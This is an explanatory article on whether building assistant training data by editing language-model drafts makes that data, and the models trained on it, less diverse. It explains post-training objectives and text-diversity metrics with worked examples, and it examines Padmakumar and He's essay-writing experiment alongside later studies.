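# Loss of diversity when training data is written by editing model drafts

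## How a model's drafts enter its own training data

Model-seeded editing is a way of producing training examples for AI assistants. A language model drafts an answer, a person corrects it, and developers train the same model or another one on the corrected text. The method grew out of an older practice in which people wrote every example answer themselves. Editing is quicker than writing and still lets a person catch errors, but it may reduce diversity in a way that can't be seen in any single answer. If one model's drafts resemble one another and editors leave most of each draft in place, a large set of edited answers could be more uniform than the same people would have written unaided. A model trained on that set could also become more uniform. Researchers call this rise in similarity homogenization, whether it occurs between different people's texts or between repeated samples from a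 model.

### A language model as a distribution over answers

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens:

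p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The model defines a distribution over all possible answers to a question rather than storing a single one, so a user who asks twice gets two samples from that distribution. Researchers call a model diverse or narrow depending roughly on how widely the distribution spreads. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens it during sampling, without changing the model.

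Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. For Meta's Llama 3 models, that text came to 15.6 trillion tokens (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gave such a model the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The continuation named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling.

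### Demonstrations and preferences

Post-training turns this text-continuing model into an assistant. It starts with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers for the model to imitate. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, represents demonstrations as pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of an instruction and a satisfactory response. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers adjust the model to give each yᵢ a higher probability when it receives xᵢ. They minimise the negative logarithm of p(yᵢ | xᵢ), computed over the answer's tokens only.

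The effect of SFT on variety is easiest to see through KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows when the second gives little probability to things that are common under the first.

Take an invented case. Half of all human writers answer a certain request with rhymed couplets, 30% with a limerick and 20% with free verse, while a model produces the three forms 80%, 15% and 5% of the time. The divergence from writers to model is

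0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.15) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) ≈ 0.25

and most of the positive part comes from the free verse that the model has nearly dropped.

Lambert shows that minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising this divergence from the demonstrations to the model, because the two differ only by a term that depends on the demonstrations and that training cannot change. In this direction, the divergence is heavily penalised wherever the model assigns low probability to a kind of answer found in the demonstrations, so SFT pushes the model to cover every kind of answer in the data. With plenty of data, a flexible enough model would reproduce the mix in the demonstrations. If editing drafts had cut the share of free verse from a fifth to a twentieth, the model would write free verse a twentieth of the time. On this account, the risk to diversity comes less from the SFT objective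 than from the mix of demonstrations.

Preference training usually comes next. Here an annotator, or another model, compares two answers to one prompt and marks the better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these judgements and then adjust the language model to earn high scores. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, give the standard formula:

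R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β × KL(new model ‖ SFT model)

RM is the reward model's score. The second term penalizes drift from the model that SFT produced, and β sets the weight of that penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

RLHF corresponds to minimising a KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the model to an ideal distribution set by the reward. A model can then concentrate on one kind of high-scoring answer, with little penalty for ignoring the rest. This complicates any study of edited drafts, because a finished assistant has usually gone through both stages. If its answers are monotonous, the cause may be preference training rather than the demonstrations.

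### One prompt, three ways to a demonstration

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an earlier model, includes a prompt and answer that an annotator wrote from scratch. The prompt asks for a poem to help the user remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, with a line for each element. The answer is in rhymed lines, in which helium is there "for balloons to have fun" and boron helps to keep things clean. The form, jokes and mistakes are all the annotator's own, and someone else might have written a ballad, or ten terse lines with a pun in each.

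Now suppose that the annotator instead receives a draft in rhymed couplets that opens by announcing that chemistry is an adventure and puts carbon before boron. For *Beemo* (2024), a benchmark that pairs machine-generated answers with versions edited by experts, editors were told to read the prompt and the response, judge whether the response was relevant, check facts where necessary, correct errors while improving style and fluency, and proofread the result. The recommended edit effort, which is the share of the draft that the editor changes, was 20% to 40%, so more than half of the draft remains. An editor who works this way will swap boron and carbon and fix a line that doesn't scan, but will very likely keep the couplets and may keep the opening, since none of these steps requires the editor to ask whether a different poem would have been as good.

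In the last version of the story, the draft has boron and carbon in the right order, and the annotator accepts it unchanged. Often the annotator picks the best of several drafts. This is curation, where a human choice shapes the data but the model writes every word. *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024), on another Chinese model, describes a workflow that combines editing and acceptance. Annotators rank several responses and must modify the best one only if it falls short of the required standard. A dataset made this way contains both edited and unedited drafts, and the unedited share will probably grow as the drafting model improves.

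### Why developers prefer editing

*SynthBio* (Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2021) was an early proposal to change dataset authoring "from a writing task to an editing task". Yuan and colleagues argued that good human-written text is slow and expensive to collect. They added that some tasks are too complex for an average crowd worker to finish in a reasonable time, so datasets written by people tend to consist of short texts. In their workflow, a model wrote a first draft and a person revised or discarded it. They expected this to be faster than writing from scratch and to give better results than using the model alone.

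Quality has since become as strong a reason as speed for using model drafts. *Llama 2* reports that Meta's researchers compared 180 handwritten demonstrations with samples from their own fine-tuned model, found the samples "often competitive" with the human work, and moved annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them. It adds that a model that only imitates annotators cannot write better than the best of them, while a model's own samples may go in directions that no annotator would have tried. This last point weakens the worry about uniformity, because a draft can in principle add something to the data that its editor would never have thought of.

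By the November 2026 edition, Lambert considers the matter largely settled for SFT, because stronger models now produce better answers than most human writers can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Much of the human work has moved to writing prompts and to tasks at the edge of what models can do. Editing model drafts may produce less varied data than writing demonstrations by hand, but many developers would otherwise use unedited drafts, and an editor's changes could improve on those.

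### Variety among writers, samples and prompts

"Diversity" covers several things here, and an experiment on one of them can leave the others untouched.

A shared drafting model most directly threatens diversity among writers, which is the variation between people who do the same task. Meta's researchers observe that even among proficient annotators "each individual writes with significant variation". Annotators who edit one model's drafts all start from whatever that model tends to produce, instead of each having their own starting point.

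Kirk and colleagues measure a trained model's diversity from its samples in two ways. For per-input diversity, they draw 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, score how much the 16 differ from one another, and average the scores over the prompts. For cross-input diversity, they take one answer to each prompt and score how much those answers differ from one another. A model that always gives the same elements poem, the same apology letter and the same lasagne recipe scores low on per-input diversity but may score high on cross-input diversity. The cross-input measure detects repetition across prompts, such as opening every answer with a compliment and closing it with an offer of further help.

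Many demonstration datasets contain only one answer per prompt, so they don't directly show how two writers would have answered the same prompt differently. Differences between writers appear only as variation across prompts, and the model has to learn from that variation how much its answers to a single prompt should vary. A dataset can therefore cover a wide range of topics and still teach only one way of answering.

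### Wrong answers and good alternatives

Developers sometimes want less diversity. Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem 16 times. Four answers are wrong in different ways, and the other twelve reach the right answer by three different methods. Training that eliminates the four errors lowers almost any diversity score without losing anything useful. If training also eliminates two of the three methods, the score falls again, and the model loses valuable ways to solve the problem.

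In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measure diversity across all of a model's outputs and again across only the correct ones. They call the diversity lost because errors disappear the quality-control component, and the narrowing that remains among correct answers the residual. The residual matters in practice because several techniques depend on varied samples. A system may draw many answers and take the most frequent, or it may need only one success among many attempts, and neither technique gains much when all the attempts are alike. On creative and value-laden questions, a user may be looking for the alternatives themselves.

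Their method needs an answer key, which exists for arithmetic and for code with tests but not for the elements poem. An editor who corrects the order of boron and carbon removes an error, while one who is told to improve style and replaces an odd but vivid image with a smoother one may remove a good alternative. The two edits look the same in the finished dataset. *Llama 2* says that a model learns the "tail-end of poorly executed annotation" along with its annotators' variety. Some of that tail should be removed, but unusual work and bad work are hard to separate there.

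### The chain from draft to user

The argument that editing model drafts does harm has five steps, and each needs its own evidence. For example, an experiment in which people write with a model's help provides evidence about the first two steps, but doesn't show what happens when a model trains on the resulting text.

1. **Drafts resemble one another.** They must do so more than answers by different people would. The link weakens if developers draw drafts from several unlike models.
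2. **Edited text keeps their features.** Whether it does depends on edit effort and on where the edits fall. An editor can change a third of the words and leave the structure and the argument alone, or change one sentence and reverse the conclusion.
3. **Training on it narrows the model.** Here the comparison matters. Almost any demonstrations will make a pre-trained model less erratic, so the relevant rival is a model trained on handwritten answers to the same prompts. A model that trains on its own edited drafts is also a special case, since the edits are the only part of the text that it did not already tend to produce, and they could even widen its range a little.
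4. **The narrower model writes the next drafts.** Repetition turns a single loss into a self-consuming loop, in which each version learns from the output of earlier ones. If the drafts come from a separate model that stays fixed, the trained model may inherit that model's habits, but no loop forms.
5. **Users are worse off.** A person who asks one factual question sees one answer and may be better served by a narrow, reliable model. Harm requires somebody who wanted alternatives and could not get them, a technique that fails without varied samples, or a large number of people whose own writing and opinions drift together because they consult the same assistant.

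## How homogenization is measured

Each step in the argument against model-seeded editing is a claim that some texts are more alike than others, so testing it requires a way to measure similarity. Lexical diversity scores count repeated words and phrases, while semantic diversity scores compare meanings. The same texts can look varied on one kind of score and uniform on the other.

Two invented sets of answers to the question "How can I fall asleep faster?" illustrate the problem. The first set gives one piece of advice in three wordings:

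- Avoid your phone before bed.
- Put screens away each evening.
- Switch off devices at night.

The second set gives three pieces of advice in one sentence pattern:

- Try a cooler room tonight.
- Try a warm bath tonight.
- Try a dull book tonight.

### Repeated words and phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The simplest lexical measure is the share of unique n-grams, the number of different n-grams divided by the total. The screen answers contain 15 words, all different, and score 1.00. The "try a" answers have only 9 different words out of 15 and score 0.60. They score higher on word pairs, with 10 different pairs out of 12, because longer runs repeat less often.

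The choice of n also makes a large difference in real text. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, collected short argumentative essays from hired writers. In the essays written without a model, the share of unique n-grams was 0.12 for single words and 0.99 for five-word runs.

Repetition rate is the share of distinct n-grams that occur more than once. Three of the nine distinct words in the "try a" answers recur ("try", "a" and "tonight"), which gives 0.33, while the screen answers score zero. The measure comes from machine translation research, where the usual version combines n-grams of one to four words and counts them inside a sliding window of 1,000 words. The window keeps a large corpus from scoring as more repetitive just because it is large. *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection* (Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues, 2021) uses repetition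 rate for that reason to compare successive batches of edited model output.

They also needed to know whether each batch added anything to the previous ones, and for that they used novelty. This rests on Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together. Novelty is one minus that figure:

novelty = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a dataset already contains the answer "Try a cooler room tonight". The new answer "Try a warm bath tonight" has three words in common with it, out of seven distinct words across the two, so its novelty is 0.57. "Lower your bedroom's temperature" has no words in common with the existing answer and gets the maximum score of 1, although it gives the same advice.

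### Similarity between pairs of texts

Another approach is to compare every text with every other. Padmakumar and He define the homogenization score of an essay d as its average similarity to the other essays on the same topic. With n essays on the topic:

hom(d) = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ sim(d, d′)

The sum runs over the other essays d′, and averaging hom(d) over all the essays gives a score for the whole collection. The result depends on the similarity measure used for sim.

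A common choice is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words and the texts have a and b words, the similarity is 2L / (a + b). Any two of the "try a" answers share "try a … tonight", so they score 2 × 3 / (5 + 5) = 0.60. Any two of the screen answers have no words in common, so they score zero.

BERTScore is more lenient because it can give partial credit for words with related meanings, such as "phone" and "devices". It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to words or passages so that similar meanings get similar lists. For each word in one text, BERTScore finds the closest word in the other, then averages the similarities.

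BERTScore should in principle detect that the screen answers all give the same advice, but it can be rather insensitive. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares news summaries from six language models with text by journalists, all cut to the same length. Average BERTScore similarity ranged only from 0.658 to 0.676 across the nine sources, and journalists' texts had both the lowest and the highest averages. On other scores, the models' text was more repetitive. Finding no difference on BERTScore is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

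### Counting ideas

Semantic measures mostly start from an embedding of a whole sentence or answer. Cosine similarity between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity, and mean embedding distance is the average cosine distance over all pairs of answers.

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) uses the median instead, because a few outlandish ideas shift it less. It also measures the highest similarity between a person's idea and any AI example that person saw. This second measure is useful for edited drafts because texts can become more similar to each other without becoming more similar to the model's output.

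Differences on embedding measures can be large. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), a study of essay writing with chatbots, essays written by AI alone had 63.6% lower semantic dispersion than essays written by people alone.

Another method is to group answers that make the same point and count the groups. Padmakumar and He had a language model summarise each essay as a list of key points, about seven on average. They then merged similar points into clusters and divided the number of clusters by the number of points to get the share of unique key points. The result depends on how similar two points must be to count as one. Among the unassisted essays, the share was 0.98 at a strict threshold and 0.54 at a loose one, so scores are informative only when compared at the same threshold.

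Another limitation is that this method measures the distance between key points as one minus ROUGE-L, so two points with the same meaning but no words in common would count as different. The measure captures ideas only to the extent that the summarising model words the same idea the same way each time.

If each answer belongs to exactly one group, researchers can also calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. The screen answers form one group and have an entropy of zero. The "try a" answers form three equal groups and have an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, and the exponential of this entropy gives the number of ideas, three.

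The Vendi score does much the same without forcing answers into groups. It starts with a table of the similarities between all K answers, with ones on the diagonal, and divides every entry by K. The eigenvalues λ of that table are K numbers that add up to one. A single large eigenvalue means that most of the answers are versions of one thing. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

and it runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to K, when they are all unrelated. It can be read as an effective number of distinct answers.

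Suppose every pair of screen answers has an embedding similarity of 0.90 and every pair of "try a" answers has a similarity of 0.20. The eigenvalues are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033 for the screen answers, and 0.467, 0.267 and 0.267 for the "try a" answers. The effective number of answers is therefore 1.3 for the screen answers and 2.9 for the "try a" answers.

| Measure | Screen answers | "Try a" answers | More diverse |
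|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unique words | 1.00 | 0.60 | Screen |
| Repetition rate (single words) | 0 | 0.33 | Screen |
| Mean ROUGE-L similarity | 0 | 0.60 | Screen |
| Share of unique ideas, grouped by a reader | 0.33 | 1.00 | "Try a" |
| Mean embedding distance (assumed) | 0.10 | 0.80 | "Try a" |
| Vendi score (from assumed similarities) | 1.3 | 2.9 | "Try a" |

Mean distance and the Vendi score agree here, but they don't always. Four answers that form two identical pairs, with nothing in common between the pairs, have a mean distance of 0.67 and a Vendi score of 2. Four answers that are each 0.67 from every other have the same mean distance but a Vendi score of about 3.5. A model that always gives one of two stock answers could therefore score quite well on mean distance.

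Diversity in wording and diversity in meaning also diverge outside toy examples. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) finds that entropy over groups of meanings correlates unevenly with lexical scores. Karouzos and colleagues found that later training of the Olmo 3 models made their answers less varied in meaning, while the vocabulary stayed as varied or became more so. Someone who checks a dataset of edited drafts with n-gram counts alone could therefore miss most of the editing's effect.

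### Corpus size, length and topic

A well-known flaw of the share of unique n-grams is that it falls as the text gets longer. Each additional n-gram adds one to the total, but it adds to the number of unique n-grams only if it has not occurred before. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to early psychological research on children's speech, where a child's score dropped the more the child said.

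The ratio of different words to total words can fall sharply as a text gets longer, even when the writer's habits stay the same. For example, a writer who draws every word at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, all equally likely, will use about 95 different words in a 100-word text, a ratio of 0.95. The ratio falls to 0.63 in 1,000 words, about 632 of them different, and to 0.10 in 10,000 words.

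Liu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of different words N by the number that such a random writer would be expected to produce. With a vocabulary of V words and a text of C words:

EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C])

Liu and colleagues call the result expectation-adjusted distinct, and the random writer now scores 1 at any length. They tested it on ten dialogue systems against crowd workers' ratings of diversity. On one dataset, two of the systems had the same uncorrected score of 2.35. The one with longer replies scored higher after the correction (5.23 against 4.80), and the raters also found it more diverse. Across the ten systems, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on that dataset, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. Ten systems is a small sample for comparing correlations. The correction also assumes that all words are equally common,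 which is never true of real language, and on Twitter data the corrected score still fell for longer texts.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* shows the same bias in news articles. Its diversity score is the sum of the shares of unique one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences, so the maximum is 4. Whole articles, averaging 452 words, scored 2.64. The first three sentences of the same articles, averaging 76 words, scored 3.04.

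Text length can change which model's writing looks most repetitive. One common measure is the compression ratio, a file's size before compression divided by its size afterwards, so repetitive text has a higher ratio. In a comparison of full summaries from one news dataset, StableLM had the highest ratio and wrote the longest summaries. When the summaries were cut to equal length, Llama 2 had the highest ratio by a wide margin (2.96, against 2.39 for StableLM).

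Length bias can hide a difference in diversity as well as create one. Volunteers wrote the instructions in the Open Assistant dataset, while a language model generated those in Alpaca. Their compression ratios were fairly close, at 2.89 and 3.12, but after controlling for length they were 2.37 and 3.30. If model drafts and handwritten answers differ in length, a comparison of datasets built from them needs the same control to be meaningful.

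Topic also distorts pairwise similarity scores. Suppose that two answers on the same topic have an average similarity of 0.20 and two answers on different topics 0.05. In a large dataset spread evenly over ten topics, a random pair shares a topic one time in ten, so the average similarity is about 0.065. With only two topics, it is 0.125. The second dataset looks almost twice as homogeneous even if the writers in both are equally original. Padmakumar and He avoid this by comparing essays only within a topic, but demonstration datasets with a single answer per prompt contain few same-topic pairs.

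### Edit effort and the share of a draft that survives

The usual measure of edit effort is HTER, which also comes from machine translation. It is the smallest number of edits needed to turn the draft into the corrected text, divided by the number of words in the corrected text. An edit can insert, delete, replace or move words. Fanton and colleagues use HTER to measure a reviewer's edits to model output and treat 0.4 as the upper limit for a draft that is easy to fix. They calculate it for all accepted texts and for the modified ones alone, because drafts accepted unchanged score zero and lower the average.

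HTER does not measure how much an edit changes the meaning. Changing "Try a warm bath tonight" to "Avoid a warm bath tonight" reverses the advice, but it takes one edit in five words and scores only 0.20. Changing the original to "Take a hot soak this evening" keeps the advice the same, but it takes five edits for six words and scores 0.83.

Edit effort still matters for homogenization, because it sets a rough limit on how much of each text comes from the model. The following toy calculation shows how much that share could matter. Let w be the share of every text that comes from the model, and pick one passage at random from each of two texts. Both passages are the model's with probability w², one is the model's and the other a person's with probability 2w(1 − w), and both are human with probability (1 − w)². Average similarity is then

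S(w) = w² × S_mm + 2w(1 − w) × S_mh + (1 − w)² × S_hh

where S_mm is the average similarity between two model passages, S_mh between a model passage and a human one, and S_hh between two human passages. Give these the invented values 0.40, 0.15 and 0.15:

- At w = 0.33, S = 0.044 + 0.066 + 0.067, or about 0.18.
- At w = 0.80, S = 0.256 + 0.048 + 0.006, or 0.31.

With these values the formula simplifies to 0.15 + 0.25w², so similarity rises above that of purely human text by an amount proportional to the square of the model's share. The rise is about 0.03 when the model writes a third of each text, which is close to its share in Padmakumar and He's co-written essays, and 0.16 when it writes four-fifths. The *Beemo* guidelines recommend changing between a fifth and two-fifths of a draft, which leaves the model with between four-fifths and three-fifths of the text. Even at three-fifths, the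 similarity is 0.24. By this reasoning, experiments in which people write with occasional suggestions probably understate the homogenization that occurs when people edit complete drafts.

The calculation's assumptions could make its result too high or too low. It assumes that the draft has no influence on the words an editor adds, which seems optimistic, since an editor who replaces a couplet will write another couplet. It also assumes that edits are spread evenly through the draft. If editors deliberately cut the model's stock phrases, S_mm would be lower for the remaining text, and similarity would rise less than the formula predicts. The square law is a guide to the shape of the effect but not its size, because real scores such as ROUGE-L do not average neatly over passages.

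### Admissions essays with more varied words and fewer ideas

The largest study to measure wording and ideas separately is *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues. It compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. An earlier version, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, describes the data as four natural experiments at four US universities. The researchers measured the variety of words, the variety of ideas across the sentences of each essay, and how much whole essays differed from one another. After ChatGPT's release, the variety of words rose and the other two measures fell. The shift was widespread but strongest among applicants from minority groups.

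A before-and-after comparison cannot show which applicants used ChatGPT, and other things changed in those years. *Impersonal Statements*, a still earlier version with over 160,000 essays, reports checks that ruled out the pandemic and trends from before ChatGPT's release as explanations. Three controlled experiments give more direct evidence that AI use was the cause. According to an opinion piece in the Greek newspaper To Vima, students in these experiments uploaded admissions essays from before 2022 and had AI either revise them or write new ones. Both methods made the essays more diverse in their words but less diverse in their ideas.

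Raters nevertheless judged the post-ChatGPT essays more creative. Moon and colleagues attribute this to the richer vocabulary, which raised the ratings by more than the loss of ideas lowered them. The pattern held for human and AI raters, even when they considered many essays together. This suggests that quality review would do little to protect a dataset from homogenization, even if reviewers saw many edited drafts together.

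In human writing, varied words and varied ideas usually go together, which may be why raters treat one as a sign of the other. In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how closely creativity ratings track new ideas. They used 1,600 essays from three other samples of college applicants, from 2018 to 2022, and 1,000 essays by GPT-5-mini on the same prompts. For each essay, they calculated how far its sentences lay from the dense clusters of common ideas and how weakly those sentences belonged to any single cluster. The creativity ratings came from a model trained on the judgements of 22 creativity researchers. On essays not used in its training, the model's ratings correlated at 0.82 with the researchers' average ratings.

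Human essays that went further beyond the common ideas received clearly higher creativity ratings (standardized slope 0.67). Among the AI essays the slope was 0.05, so ratings were almost unrelated to how unusual an essay's ideas were. In a larger set of 8,681 human essays, those further from what the AI tended to write also got higher ratings (slope 0.33). At least in this genre, then, the variation missing from AI text does not seem to be mainly bad writing.

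To Vima reports that in the controlled experiments, essays that AI revised stayed more distinct from one another than essays it wrote from scratch. A person had supplied the story and structure of the revised essays. In model-seeded editing, the model supplies the structure and a person revises it, so what kept the revised essays distinct now comes from the model.

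## The essay experiment with GPT-3 and InstructGPT

Much of the concern that shared models make writing more uniform comes from an essay experiment that Padmakumar and He ran between March and July 2023. They found that people who wrote with InstructGPT, a feedback-tuned model, produced more similar essays, and they warned that future models might train on such text and spread the similarity further. They did not train a model themselves, and none of their writers started from a finished draft.

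### Three essays per session

Padmakumar and He hired 38 freelancers through Upwork. All were native English speakers in the United States with some experience of writing or copyediting. In each session, a writer produced three essays of about 300 words on three different questions, one alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, in random order. The ten questions came from a New York Times series for students and included whether colleges should pay their athletes and whether it is selfish to climb dangerous mountains. Each person completed one to three sessions, for a total of 300 essays, ten on each question in each condition.

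The GPT-3 model, davinci, was a base model, with pre-training but no post-training. OpenAI had tuned the InstructGPT model, text-davinci-003, on human feedback. Both models ran in the same editor. When a writer pressed the tab key, the model offered five continuations of the essay, each up to 30 tokens long, or about a sentence. The writer could accept one, accept one and rewrite it, or ignore all five. Both models used a temperature of 0.9 and a penalty on repeated words, so low-randomness sampling can't explain uniform suggestions. The software logged every keystroke, so it could trace each character of the finished essay to the writer or the model.

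Writers used the two models about equally. They asked for suggestions nine or ten times per essay and accepted one about 70% of the time. Model text made up 32% of the characters in the InstructGPT essays and 36% in the GPT-3 essays, so heavier use of InstructGPT can't explain a stronger effect on its essays. The instructions probably raised both shares, because they required at least five requests per essay and encouraged more.

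### Small differences, mostly in one direction

Padmakumar and He compared the essays both in full and as lists of key points.

| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-point similarity, ROUGE-L | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Key-point similarity, BERTScore | 0.6305 | 0.6284 | 0.6437 |
| Full-text similarity, ROUGE-L | 0.1498 | 0.1523 | 0.1621 |
| Full-text similarity, BERTScore | 0.6044 | 0.6130 | 0.6318 |
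| Share of unique five-word runs | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.977 |
| Share of unique key points (threshold 0.6) | 0.941 | 0.927 | 0.877 |

The InstructGPT essays were the most similar to one another on all four similarity scores. The differences from both other groups were statistically significant but small. Key-point similarity on ROUGE-L was 0.0124 (8%) higher than for solo writing, a difference that a reader comparing two essays would be unlikely to notice.

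The change in five-word runs looks larger when expressed as repetition. In the solo essays, 0.9% of the runs repeated an earlier one, compared with 2.3% in the InstructGPT essays. Over a hundred essays of about 370 words each, that is roughly 340 repeats compared with 840. Many of the most frequent runs in the InstructGPT essays came from the questions, such as "keep up with the news" (14 times) and "on animal welfare when humans" (12 times). Solo writers more often repeated generic phrases such as "but on the other hand". An editor who knew to look for phrases from the prompt could remove most of them from a draft.

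Missing ideas are harder to restore, because an editor working on a single essay can't see which points are absent from the collection. The share of unique key points fell from 0.941 to 0.877, which is about 44 fewer distinct points among nearly 700.

The significance tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence. The t-test treats the essays' similarity scores as independent observations, but one unusual essay shifts all ten scores on its question. The results also vary by topic. Padmakumar and He found that InstructGPT essays were significantly more similar than solo essays on eight of the ten questions when they compared full texts, but on only six when they compared key points.

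Essays written with GPT-3 were not significantly more similar on average than solo essays, but they fall between the solo and InstructGPT essays in every row of the table except one. On ROUGE-L, the rise in key-point similarity with GPT-3 was about a third of the rise with InstructGPT, and the experiment may have been too small to distinguish an effect of that size from zero. The GPT-3 essays did differ significantly from the solo essays in key-point similarity on five individual questions, so changes in opposite directions may also have cancelled out in the average.

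The researchers rated ten essays from each condition for relevance, grammar and depth of discussion, and found no clear differences. Essays written with InstructGPT scored 3.80 for depth, against 3.95 for the solo essays. The loss of variety came with no visible gain in quality, although 30 essays are too few to detect anything but a large gain.

### Where the similarity came from

InstructGPT could have made the essays more alike by supplying similar text to everyone, or by changing what people wrote themselves. The difference matters for annotators who edit model drafts. If the similarity comes only from the model's text, every sentence they replace reduces it, but if they also absorb the model's arguments and phrasing, their replacements will be more uniform too.

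Padmakumar and He first compared the five suggestions that a writer received for each request. Average ROUGE-L similarity among the five was 0.20 for InstructGPT and 0.11 for GPT-3. This measures variety within one request, but homogenization depends on whether different writers receive similar text. They tested this more directly by having each model write essays on the ten questions with no human contribution. InstructGPT's essays were again significantly more alike than GPT-3's.

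They then used the keystroke logs to separate the human and machine text in the co-written essays. The five-word sequences that people typed themselves had similar frequency distributions in all three conditions, while those from InstructGPT repeated common phrases more often. Most of the effect on wording therefore came from the model's text.

To determine whether each key point came from a person or the model, the researchers matched it to the sentence with which it had the most overlap, and credited the model if more than half of that sentence's characters came from a suggestion. For example, they credited InstructGPT with one essay's point that screen time during the pandemic was everyone's problem and not just students', because most of the matching sentence came from the model. In both conditions, the median share of key points credited to the model was about 0.4. InstructGPT's points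 were more alike than GPT-3's, while the points credited to people were about equally alike in the two conditions.

Padmakumar and He conclude that assistance affected neither people's word choice nor their arguments, and they call this a relatively optimistic picture. The evidence on arguments is weaker than the evidence on wording. It only compares people who wrote with InstructGPT to people who wrote with GPT-3, so it would miss any influence that both models had on their users. It has no solo baseline because, as the researchers note, the human points in a co-written essay are only part of its argument and aren't comparable with the full list from a solo essay. The study also credits points by counting characters, without tracing where the ideas came from, so someone who reads five suggestions, rejects them all and then makes the same argument in different words gets full credit for it.

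### From continuations to complete drafts

Writers in the experiment chose their thesis, and usually some of the argument, before pressing the tab key, and the model continued their text. Two writers with opposite views on paying athletes were therefore likely to get different suggestions, even from a very repetitive model. A draft given to an annotator for correction is based on the prompt alone, so it reflects none of the annotator's own thinking.

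The model's share of the text is also larger. The *Beemo* guidelines imply a share of three-fifths to four-fifths. If the increase in similarity scales with the square of that share, as in the mixing calculation, full-text ROUGE-L would rise by about 0.042 to 0.075 instead of 0.0123. Average similarity would then be 0.19 to 0.22, compared with 0.15 for solo writing. This is a rough extrapolation, and the essays give it limited support, because those with a larger share of InstructGPT text were only weakly more similar to the others.

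Editors might also change more of a draft than these shares imply, or make changes that matter more. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomized trials in which complete AI drafts were strikingly alike, and people's edits and further requests recovered much of the lost diversity but not all. However, the participants were producing their own story or product pitch and could earn a bonus for its originality or its quality. Annotators correcting someone else's answer to a set standard have less reason to make it distinctive.

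People may also edit a draft less when it is fluent. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that researchers who didn't know the source of a scientific abstract changed about 63 fewer characters when an AI had written it. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that human revision of AI stories raised their diversity but lowered their creativity ratings, while human planning raised diversity and kept the ratings at the AI's level. This suggests that annotators who edit model drafts join the process at a poor stage for adding variety.

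Time on the job could also matter. Padmakumar and He's 2024 talk, *Does Writing With Language Models (LLMs) Reduce Content Diversity?*, lists the study's limits as brief interactions, a single way of using the model, and writers hired for the task. An annotator might correct the same model's drafts for months. Some annotators would probably come to see the model's habits as normal good writing, while others would learn to spot and delete them. One-off essays can't show which tendency is stronger.

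Opinion essays, such as one on whether audiobooks are as good as print, also leave more room for disagreement than many of the prompts in a demonstration dataset, such as one asking what year a treaty was signed. *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026) pools 19 studies of co-creation and also finds a small effect, so the general finding does not rest on this experiment alone.

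### Base and tuned models as drafters

If tuned models homogenize text and base models don't, developers could protect diversity by drafting with a base model. Padmakumar and He tested only one of each, though, and the two OpenAI products may have differed in more than their tuning. Later studies isolate the effect of tuning better by comparing base models with tuned versions of the same models, and they find a similar gap. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), every tuned model wrote less diverse stories than its base version on every measure. The gap was usually larger when the tuned model received the request in its chat format rather than as a text to complete. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares continuations of Reddit conversations and finds that base models' continuations vary more in wording and meaning.

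The gap appears even in tasks where writing style plays almost no part. West and Potts (2025) report in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* that tuned models favour 7 when asked for a random number and become almost fully predictable in some states of games such as rock-paper-scissors.

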